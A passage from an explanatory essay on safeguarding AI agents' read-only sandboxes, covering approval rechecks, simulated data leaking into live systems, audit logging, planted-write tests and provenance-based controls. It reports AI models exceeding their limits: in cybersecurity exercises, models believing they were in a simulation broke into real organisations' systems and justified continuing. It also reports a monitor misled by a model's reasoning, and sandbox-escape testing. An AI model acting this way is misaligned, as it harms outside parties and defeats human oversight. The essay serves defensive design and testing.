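Recomputing gives the buyer a new draft for the right quantity, 220 units at £880. The manager approved 720 units, so the new draft needs her approval even though it costs less. It must also replace the old one permanently. Otherwise, if the colleague cancels her order, the condition on the old draft becomes true again, and the firm could commit both drafts and buy 940 units. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to approvals, so once a relevant fact has changed, the old approval stays invalid even if the fact changes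 back. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties an approval to one state of the data and a single use, so an approved payment becomes invalid if the firm blocks the vendor before paying.

Returning drafts to reviewers uses up the attention they need for careful review. Bhadane and colleagues ran 42 scripted cases, including an insurance payment whose amount rose above the limit for junior approval. Rechecking approvals after relevant changes reduced harmful actions from 15 to 1 out of 23, but increased the number of actions sent to a person from 5 to 14 out of 43. These results probably overstate the benefit, because the comparison system never rechecked anything and some of the researchers work for a vendor in this field. The one remaining harmful action came from a change after the system had released the action but before it took effect, when no commit check could have caught it.

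It makes sense to return a draft only when a condition fails, and to recompute it before returning it. The manager can then see both versions and the reason for the change, such as "A colleague has ordered 500 units. The shortfall is now 220." The agent should get a specific reason too. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often the models tried them again. When the message reported only a version change and included possibly outdated data, models retried after 48.2% of blocks. Supplying current data instead reduced the retry rate to 26.6%. Adding that a condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%.

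If the data change faster than the manager can review drafts, the order won't be placed, however good the explanation. She could instead approve a limit, such as "order the current shortfall, up to 720 units, at no more than £4 each". The commit program would then check the data and calculate the quantity in the same transaction, and order 220 units. She wouldn't know the exact order in advance, and the firm would have to trust the formula. This works for quantities, which the program can safely reduce, but not for an email to the supplier, because she needs to see the wording.

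## When a simulation sets off real actions

Reviews and commit checks protect the live system only from actions that pass through a draft. But simulations have set off real actions without a draft, usually while the people running them believed nothing real could happen. The table shows four ways this could happen at the buyer's firm and the main defence against each.

| What goes wrong | At the buyer's firm | Main defence |
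|---|---|---|
| The simulation has a connection to live systems | The agent's trial order reaches the real wholesaler | Separate logins and networks |
| Somebody takes simulated data for real data | The warehouse plans for a delivery on day 24 | A mark that travels with the data |
| Simulated inputs drive real outputs | An invented stock figure leads to a real purchase | Receivers that refuse marked messages |
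| People treat a scenario as a forecast | Customers hear of a shortage and stock up | No automatic subscriptions to scenario results |

### A simulation with a connection to live systems

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems, partly to decide which safeguards the models need before release. A common test is a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret text from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that provided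 the test environment, knew about the error.

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached one of the three organisations. At about one run in 23,500, a short test could miss the problem. Anthropic had spoken to two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

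In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The four incidents took place in seven runs and involved four models.

| Model | Runs | What it concluded about its targets | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Part of the exercise | No, it used up its budget of text |
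| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real, but part of the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated | No, the session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated at first, later real | Yes, after recognising a real company |

Mythos 5 came close to the right answer early on, when it wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. The research model ran a series of tests to find out whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company off limits and stopped.

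### What the word "simulation" does to a model

In its July statement, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure in which the models had acted on false information. In its September assessment, it partly withdrew this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. To learn more, its researchers restarted the models from points in the recorded runs, changed what the models had seen or reasoned, and counted the actions they then took.

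The clearest evidence that the belief matters comes from the research model. The researchers restarted it many times from the moment it originally stopped.

| Change to the record | Replays in which the model stopped within 10 actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Fictitious details in place of the real company's | 0% |
| A neutral sentence added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| A sentence stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
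| A sentence stating that the target is real | 100% |

The first row also means the original stop was probably lucky. In July, Anthropic had cited that stop as a hopeful sign that newer models respond better.

Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. When the researchers added signs of a genuine system just before the model committed to its harmful plan, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It abandoned its original route only when told outright in a message that the machine was live on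 the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Its claims about being in a simulation may therefore have been partly a way to justify a plan it was already following.

A model can identify its target as real and still act against it, as Opus 4.7 did. When the researchers added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of replays in which the model acted against it fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the share to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it judged that it had permission.

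Calling a task a simulation can make a model less cautious without limiting what it can affect. The evidence doesn't support a much broader conclusion, because the models in these exercises were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for an attack. However, a model can also take unauthorised actions when nobody has falsely told it that a task is a simulation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 did so on the live internet in a test where the institute had deliberately given it access.

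The lesson still applies to a read-only sandbox, because its designer has good reason to tell the agent that the work is hypothetical. Otherwise the agent might hesitate to try an order for 7,200 units to see what the warehouse plan would look like. But telling the agent "Nothing you do here is real" is dangerous, because one forgotten connection makes it false. It would be better to name the tools whose changes stay in the scenario, and to tell the agent to treat everything else as real and report it.

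Anthropic's experiments suggest two ways to make such instructions more effective. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had read the reminder three steps earlier. A sandbox could therefore repeat the limits alongside the results of each tool call. The agent also needs a way to give up. The research model began searching the internet after its assigned target had shut down. When the researchers restarted it from that point with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command within four steps in every replay. The early version of Opus 4.6 had such a command, but a configuration error kept it from working, and the model tried to give up eight times before the run ended.

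### Separate logins and networks

Instructions of this kind only make an attempt less likely. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, says in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control." Containment depends on the closed network and restricted logins described earlier. If either company's network had been closed as planned, the models would not have affected anyone outside it, whatever they believed about the network.

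One of Anthropic's incidents began because the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one with a website. People who build test environments can avoid this by using addresses that end in ".test" or ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that they never lead to a real site. A read-only sandbox can't do this because its base state is live data, which includes the supplier's real email address and the wholesaler's real ordering page. If the network block fails, the agent already has real addresses it could act on.

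A monitor can make the same mistake as the agent it watches. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. For the research model, including the reasoning helped, since the monitor relied on the model's own remarks about harm. A firm could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm.

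### Simulated data taken for real

On 9 November 1979, displays at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which warns the United States and Canada of missile attacks, showed a mass attack on its way, including more than 200 missiles fired from submarines. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the alarm to test data that had entered the live warning computers.

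*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, explains that the duty staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and followed the procedure for a real one. Meanwhile, the system automatically sent the warning to other command centres. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), ten fighter aircraft then took off, as did the plane from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, though he wasn't on board. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. By one account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

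Those other systems exposed the error because they didn't depend on NORAD's computers. Two other command centres received data directly from the satellites and radars, and within a minute officers there noticed that the sensors were working normally and showed no attack. Senior officers ruled the alarm false in less than six minutes. A firm can copy this arrangement cheaply. Before the warehouse rearranges its work around a delivery on day 24, it could check the date against the supplier's own confirmation, which the sandbox cannot alter.

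According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack was running to test the computers when its output moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. The Archive describes newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape as a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. The cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

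NORAD had no known fault to repair, so it had to separate the test system from the live one. Defense Secretary Harold Brown first banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned, but this rule worked only as long as people followed it. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test site with equivalent computers, so that nobody needed to run tests on the live system.

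Two further false alarms, on 3 and 6 June 1980, came from test messages that looked too much like real ones. NORAD had been checking its communication lines by sending other command posts ordinary attack warnings with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty component replaced some of the zeros with other digits, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Afterwards NORAD replaced these warnings with standard communications test messages, which have a different format. A simulated record should differ from a live one in more than its values, because otherwise a single wrong value can turn one into the other.

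Test data can also be shown as real after it has left its owner's systems. On the evening of 3 July 2017, some financial websites showed the shares of several large technology companies at $123.47 each. Nasdaq, the US stock exchange where the shares trade, told Fortune (2017) that the actual prices had not changed and that nobody had completed a trade at the false price. According to Fox Business' *Trading Glitch Briefly Sets Apple, Amazon and Microsoft Stock Prices at $123.47*, a real move to that price would have taken $396 billion off Amazon's market value and added $415 billion to Microsoft's.

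The false prices were test data of a kind that goes out every day, a Nasdaq spokesman told TechCentral. In a statement carried by Computerworld, Nasdaq blamed outside companies that had "improperly propagated the data". A person familiar with one of those companies told Fox Business that Nasdaq had changed its testing procedures without warning them. Nasdaq replied that it had sent out the day's schedule a week earlier. The market had closed three hours early for a public holiday, so one possible explanation is that a company that recognised test prices by the time of day mistook them for real ones. Judging by the dispute, some recipients probably couldn't tell from the price record alone whether the prices were real.

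### A mark that travels with the data

In the buyer's sandbox, the record for each simulated figure should therefore label it as simulated and give the name of the scenario and the time of the base state. A banner at the top of the screen isn't enough, because it isn't copied when somebody copies a row into a spreadsheet.

Marks in the record can also get lost if an old program drops fields it doesn't recognise, and the unmarked "day 24" then looks like live data. It is safer to mark the live data as well and have the warehouse system refuse any delivery date without a live mark. The purchasing system could add a digital signature to each date, which is a code that other programs can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the sandbox doesn't have the key, the scenario's date has no valid signature, even if its label is lost. But the firm has to change every live program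 that uses delivery dates, so it might start with the few that can order or move goods without a person's help.

A signature also doesn't help a person who reads the date on a screen or hears it from a colleague, so the scenario's name has to be next to the date.

### Simulated inputs that drive real outputs

Some products use the word "sandbox" for the reverse of a read-only sandbox. HiveMQ, which makes software that passes messages between industrial machines and business systems, describes one such mode in *Train Your Agent (Sandbox)*. The mode replaces readings from databases, files and sensors with plausible made-up values, such as a temperature between 18 and 30 °C, but the agent still sends real emails, opens real support tickets and calls other companies' systems.

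HiveMQ says clearly that it does this, and does it on purpose so that a customer can watch a demonstration from beginning to end. It recommends a separate environment with real data for testing whether an agent is ready for live use. SuiteOp's *Agent Sandbox* describes a similar arrangement, in which users can feed an agent simulated events without affecting live operations unless they have set one of its tools to "Auto". That tool then carries out real actions. A user who chose "Auto" earlier for live work may not remember the setting before running a test.

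Suppose the buyer tries out her agent in a mode like HiveMQ's, and the generator produces a made-up stock figure of 400 units. At 80 units a day, that stock would last 5 days, but the delivery is due on day 10. The agent calculates a 5-day gap and orders 400 units from the wholesaler. The order is real and costs £1,600, even though the firm already had 1,200 units in stock.

HiveMQ labels every message its agents send as based on simulated data. The label is a line at the bottom of an email or at the start of a support ticket's description. A person who reads it can ignore the message, but the wholesaler's ordering program probably reads only the product code and the quantity, so it would ship the goods.

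Users can also switch the mode on or off while an agent is running, and the change takes effect in the agent's next round of work. An agent that has been making sound purchases from real data could then start making absurd ones from invented data, through the same connections. The mode doesn't change messages from other agents, so a single decision can mix a real request from a colleague's agent with an invented stock figure.

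### Receivers that refuse marked messages

A mark protects a machine only if the machine checks it. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication between devices in electrical substations, includes this check. These devices open circuit breakers when they detect a fault, and engineers have to test them while the substation is supplying power.

A test message under this standard can carry a flag marking it as simulated. A receiving device ignores flagged messages unless an engineer has switched it to accept them, so a simulated fault doesn't cause a device that nobody is testing to open a breaker. The standard also has a mode called "test/blocked", in which a device works out its response to a test message but sends nothing to the breaker, so the engineer can see what the device would have done without interrupting the power supply.

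In HiveMQ's mode, by contrast, the sender adds a notice and leaves the handling to each receiver. A business version of the substation rule would give every order a "simulated" field and make the ordering program reject any order in which it is set. The buyer's firm can require this of its own warehouse and accounting systems but not of its wholesaler, so the firm's gateway should block every marked message before it leaves the firm. A single switch should control both inputs and outputs, so that nobody can turn on simulated inputs while outputs stay live. For a full demonstration, the firm can send the outputs to stand-in receivers.

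Refusing messages creates the opposite risk, that a necessary real action won't happen. A substation device that is accepting simulated messages stops using the real ones they replace, so if an engineer forgets to switch it back, it can't respond to a real message of that kind. Likewise, if somebody leaves the buyer's ordering program in test mode overnight, it may reject or only simulate orders the manager has approved. Test mode should end by itself after a set time, and the manager's screen should show when it is on.

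### A scenario mistaken for a forecast

The buyer's scenario assumes a delivery on day 24 but includes no estimate of how likely that is. A sentence such as "stock runs out on day 15" leaves out this assumption, so it reads like a prediction.

Suppose the delivery is on time, but the firm's customers, mostly shops, hear that the product will be unavailable for nine days. They keep buying their usual total of 80 units a day, and over the next few days they also buy 720 extra units to cover the expected gap. That leaves 480 of the firm's 1,200 units for normal sales, enough for 6 days. The delivery arrives at the close of day 10 as planned, so the firm has nothing to sell on days 7 to 10 and cannot fill orders for 320 units.

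| | No leak | Customers hear of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the close of day 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Extra purchases | 0 | 720 |
| Days of normal sales that the stock can cover | 15 | 6 |
| Delivery | Close of day 10 | Close of day 10 |
| Days without stock | 0 | 4 |

The shortage is real, although the event that was supposed to cause it never happened. Without the rumour, the firm would have 400 units left on day 10, so more than 400 units of extra purchases would cause a shortage. Customers who account for only about 56% of sales could cause one by stocking up for nine days. The shops that stocked up have plenty, while those that didn't hear the news or didn't believe it have empty shelves. To everyone outside the firm, the empty shelves seem to confirm the rumour.

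This example is hypothetical, and the size of the effect depends on how customers react. Some would wait for confirmation or switch to another product. But none of the technical defences would prevent the effect, because the sandbox has written nothing to a live table and the customers' purchases are outside events in the noninterference equation.

Many firms send some reports automatically, such as a weekly email telling customers which products will be hard to get. If such a report draws on a table that also holds scenario results, it may reveal the simulated shortage to customers without an attacker or a careless remark. An internal alert can also leak the shortage if a salesperson receives "stock-out expected on day 15" and warns her best customers.

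Therefore, nobody should receive scenario results by email, and no dashboard or planning program should load them, unless a person has opened that scenario. The fixed notice to the manager that a draft is waiting is a reasonable exception. When somebody shares a result, the condition should be in the same sentence as the number, so that a salesperson who forwards the whole sentence also passes on the condition. An example is "If the delivery slips from day 10 to day 24, we will be 720 units short."

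## Testing that nothing was written

Comparing copies of the live tables from before and after a run works as a check on a read-only sandbox only if nobody else is using the system. On a busy system, the copies differ after almost every run. If three customers each buy a unit while the buyer's scenario runs, the stock falls from 1,200 to 1,197, and the copies don't show who changed it. The comparison can also miss a write. If the scenario wrongly adds three units while customers buy three, both copies show 1,200. An email to the supplier wouldn't appear in the stock table.

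Noninterference means that the live system is in the same state it would have been in if the scenario had not run. Comparing the system before and after the scenario is not enough to test this, because other users or processes may have changed it in the meantime. Testers therefore have to identify who or what made each change, or recreate the same period without the scenario.

### Searching the log for the sandbox's writes

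pgAudit, an extension for PostgreSQL, can record each change to a database and the user who made it, according to AWS's *Using pgAudit to log database activity*. The operator gives the sandbox a login that no other program uses, turns on logging for all writes, and searches the log for that login after each run. Real sales appear under the order system's login, so they don't confuse the result.

An empty search is good evidence only if the log is complete. pgAudit's *Caveats* warns that logging is best-effort. If the server crashes or the log's disk fills up just after a change, the change may survive without an entry. An administrator can also turn auditing off with a single setting, as Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit* explains. The operator should therefore make a harmless write under another login at the start and end of each test, and confirm that the log contains both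 writes. PostgreSQL also keeps a write-ahead log for crash recovery. This log is a more complete record of changes to ordinary tables but doesn't name the user, so it is mainly useful for finding changes missing from the audit log.

Searching the log by login misses indirect effects. Suppose the scenario sends a database message and the warehouse program responds by changing a picking list. The log correctly records the warehouse program as the writer, so a search for the sandbox's login finds nothing.

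### Running two identical copies

The operator can catch indirect effects by testing the noninterference equation directly:

1. Restore the same backup to two separate servers, including the accounts and their permissions. Install the same live programs on both, and replace outside services with stand-ins.
2. Replay the same recorded hour of sales, deliveries and corrections on both.
3. Run the scenario through the sandbox on the first copy only.
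4. Compare the copies, including counters, waiting messages and every request that reached a stand-in.

If the scenario has changed a picking list or used up an order number, the copies differ, whichever program did the writing.

The two copies may also differ for harmless reasons, such as clocks, random identifiers, or two sales that finish in a different order. The operator should first replay the hour on both copies without a scenario, to see how much they differ anyway. Removing these differences, for example by giving both copies the same artificial clock, is better than ignoring the fields where they occur. An operator who ignores order numbers would miss a scenario that uses one up.

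The test covers one scenario and one hour of events. It also can't find a fault that exists only on the live system, such as a permission granted after the backup.

### Planting writes

A scenario with no attempted write to a live table doesn't show whether the database would have refused one, so the operator has to attempt a write deliberately. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about tests in which people try to make a model do harm. Interpreting a clean result requires a *positive control*, meaning cases known to be bad that show how often the test detects a problem. In the sandbox, planted writes are the positive control.

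| Where the sandbox enforces the rule | Planted attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Call a writing tool that the list omits | The tool server refuses |
| Query parser | Send a harmless read followed by an update | The parser rejects the whole message |
| Database account | Log in directly as the sandbox and update a test record | The database refuses |
| Locked session | Lock a session of an account that can write, then try to update a record and remove the lock | The database refuses both |
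| Overlay | Change a test delivery to day 24 in a scenario | The live table still shows day 10 |
| Network | Connect to an outside server that the operator owns | The connection fails and the log records it |
| Draft queue | Try to commit a test draft with the agent's login | The commit program refuses |

The operator has to test each barrier with the ones in front of it switched off, preferably on a copy. Otherwise the parser rejects the planted update, and the test doesn't show whether the account behind it can write. The operator should also let one planted write succeed on the copy to check that the log search finds it.

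A person writing such a list will probably miss some routes. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to have the model look for gaps too. The model studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic searched its own recent test records and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several configuration errors that models had exploited, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

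### Marked records and outbound connections

To look for leaks, the operator can plant a marked record, ideally in the sandbox's own snapshot. The record could be an invented supplier with an unusual name and an email address that the firm controls. If the live database never contained this supplier, any mention of it in a live table or customer report, and any email to its address, must have come from the sandbox. Some test scenarios should ask about the supplier, because an agent that never reads the record can't leak it.

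Marked records won't catch every leak, because an agent could send out a total that includes the supplier's stock without naming the supplier. The operator should also log every outbound connection the agent attempts, as Hogue-Spears recommends in SC Media's report, including those the network refuses. The log belongs on the gateway, where the agent can't edit it. It should cover requests to look up web addresses, since these can carry data too.

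Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found its open connection sooner by checking every route to the internet beforehand and reviewing network logs more thoroughly. The runs in its four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an alarm at the first unexpected connection could have left hours to intervene.

A search of the logs also has to include all of them. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first review because it overlooked a set of records. For the wider review, Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude examine the 9.2 million records flagged by that search. Anthropic found all four known incidents again in the wider review, which is some evidence that the method works, although unknown incidents may be harder to recognise.

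### What a clean record proves

Suppose each run has the same probability *p* of writing to a live system, and the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, which is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the operator can say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 0.3%.

Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The operator can measure how thorough the monitoring is by planting writes and counting how many it catches. If it catches only 60%, and real writes are equally hard to spot, 1,000 clean runs put the upper bound on the write rate at 0.5% instead of 0.3%.

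Even a rate of 0.3% is high for an agent that runs 1,000 scenarios per question, because it allows an average of three live writes per answer. A test of this size can easily miss rarer faults. Anthropic's first review found that a model had broken into a real organisation's systems in 6 of 141,006 runs. At that rate, the probability of seeing at least one such run in n runs is 1 − (1 − 6/141,006)ⁿ.

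| Independent test runs | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 23,500 | 63% |
| 70,000 | 95% |

The rate is uncertain. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same company. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents instead of six, which halves the rate and doubles the number of runs needed for a 95% chance, to about 141,000.

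Repeats are a problem for the 3/*n* bound too, because they aren't independent. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. If the 1,000 runs are 40 scenarios repeated 25 times each, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The runs then count as about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that some published AI safety results count repeated attempts at a single task, which can't replace independent trials.

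A configuration error such as an open network connection can affect every run in one environment and none in the next, so 1,000 clean runs in a sealed environment are no evidence about an unsealed one. The same error can also defeat several barriers at once. Suppose 1% of installations have an account that can write, and 1% have an open network. One installation in 10,000 has both faults if they are independent, but one in 100 does if a single careless setup procedure always causes them together.

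Real runs also differ from test runs. A thousand scenarios about late deliveries may never call the stored procedure that closes the month's accounts, which could be the one that writes. In Kaur's terms, a test that finds no writes places no limit on the rate of writes in real use unless there is reason to think the test runs resemble real ones.

A clean record of single attempts also doesn't show what an agent could do with many. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse tasks that require several steps in order. Suppose an escape takes four steps, and an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. Under their assumptions, we can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of escaping within 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress after a failure, we can say this for only 10 attempts.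 Before each new run, a sandbox should therefore delete the agent's files, notes and any login details it has found.

Planting attempts takes far fewer runs than waiting for a fault to appear. Ordinary runs might need 70,000 tries to expose an open connection, while one planted connection in each environment would normally expose it at once. Kaur shows more generally that a test's value depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe systems. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test finds a problem in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single clean trial of that test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean trials of a weaker one.

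### Guarantees by construction

Testing can't establish that a sandbox never writes to live systems, because tests cover only the scenarios that somebody runs. A designer can try to guarantee this by building the sandbox so that a live write is impossible.

The simplest method, described earlier, is to give the agent no credential that can write. This works whatever the agent tries to do, as long as the database's permission checks work and the agent can't find another login.

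*Capability-based access* goes further by removing the general login. A *capability* is an unforgeable token that identifies one object and permits particular uses of it, such as reading the stock table. The agent can use only the objects it holds capabilities for, and it can get more capabilities only from a program or person that already has them, so the designer can trace every capability the agent could ever obtain. If none of them permits a live write, the agent can't make one. This reasoning fails if a capability permits more than its name suggests, as a "run query" tool often does.

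*Information-flow labels* follow the data instead. Microsoft describes a system that labels each item an agent reads as trusted or untrusted, and records who may see it. Anything derived from several items gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Alice and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both. If the mark on simulated records worked this way, every figure calculated from "day 24" would also have the mark, and the live tables could reject them all. Garby and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for a small programming language, but a firm's version also depends on correct labels at the start and on every tool passing them along. Labels can also be too strict. After the agent reads one untrusted email from the supplier, everything it writes may count as untrusted.

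Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, proposes a finer method, developed at Columbia University. It uses *provenance*, the record of which rows in a database contributed to each row of a result. The buyer's firm could write this policy:

```
SOURCE deliveries SINK purchasing
CONSTRAINT deliveries.simulated = false
ON FAIL KILL
```

The rule applies to any query that reads from the deliveries table and writes to the purchasing table. If a simulated delivery contributed to a new purchase, the system cancels the query. Ordinary access control can't express this rule, because the agent may have permission to use both tables and the problem is how it combines them.

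Recording full provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Summers' program, Passant, avoids this by rewriting each query so that it checks the policy as it runs. This added almost no time to most of the benchmark queries. In one test of 1,000 updates, Passant blocked every invalid update and allowed every valid one. The language model GPT-5.2 was equally accurate but about 100 times slower. Models do worse when the answer depends on rows they can't see. In an experiment by DAPLab (2026), two leading models checked queries against a tax rule that half of the queries broke. Neither model was right more than half the time, and the better one rejected every query.

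Data flow control has large gaps as protection for a sandbox. If the agent types "day 24" straight into the purchasing table, the query reads no deliveries, so the policy above doesn't apply. Adding REQUIRED before the source closes this gap by rejecting any purchase that doesn't derive from a delivery record. But the method checks one query at a time, so it can't trace where the simulated date came from if the agent first copies it into a temporary table and then uses that table. DAPLab lists tracking data across queries and between tools as future work. *Environment Steering* (2026) adds that the method doesn't natively cover tool calls with side effects, such as sending an email. Passant also works outside the database, so an agent with a direct connection to the database can bypass it.

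| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential that can write | The database refuses direct writes | Correct permission checks and no other login within reach | A new permission, a function that runs with its owner's rights, a token in a forgotten file |
| Capabilities | The agent can't use anything outside its chain of capabilities | Unforgeable tokens and no ordinary logins alongside them | A tool that does more than its name suggests |
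| Information-flow labels | Labelled data can't enter places that forbid the label | Correct labels, which every tool preserves | A tool that drops labels, or an exception that is too broad |
| Data flow control | A checked query can't store rows that break a policy | Every query passes through the checker, and one query contains the whole flow | A direct connection, a temporary table, a missing policy |

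A proof covers the rules and data it describes, which may not match the real system. Wu and Gong offer formal guarantees for their policy checker, Sentinel, yet its decisions matched human reviewers' labels only 93% of the time. A sandbox's construction rules out whole classes of writes if its assumptions hold, and planted writes test whether those assumptions hold on the firm's own machines.

### Repeating the tests after each change

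Any change to tools, permissions or the network can break one of these assumptions. A new tool may have its own login. An administrator who fixes an error by granting broader access may open a route to the live tables, and a newly approved website may accept data as well as supply it. Even 70,000 clean runs can't show that a route opened later is safe.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US government catalogue, includes a control that requires an organisation to verify, after a change, that the affected safeguards are in place, work as intended and produce the desired result. The quickest way to do this for the sandbox is to repeat the planted attempts, which a program can do in minutes. The two-copy test takes longer, so the operator might save it for larger changes, such as a new database version or a new live program that reacts to database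 messages.

Some changes come from outside the firm, as when a vendor adds a "send" function to a product that could only draft. The operator may not hear of them, so the planted write attempts should also run on a schedule, ideally before each batch of scenarios. If any attempt succeeds, the sandbox should not start.
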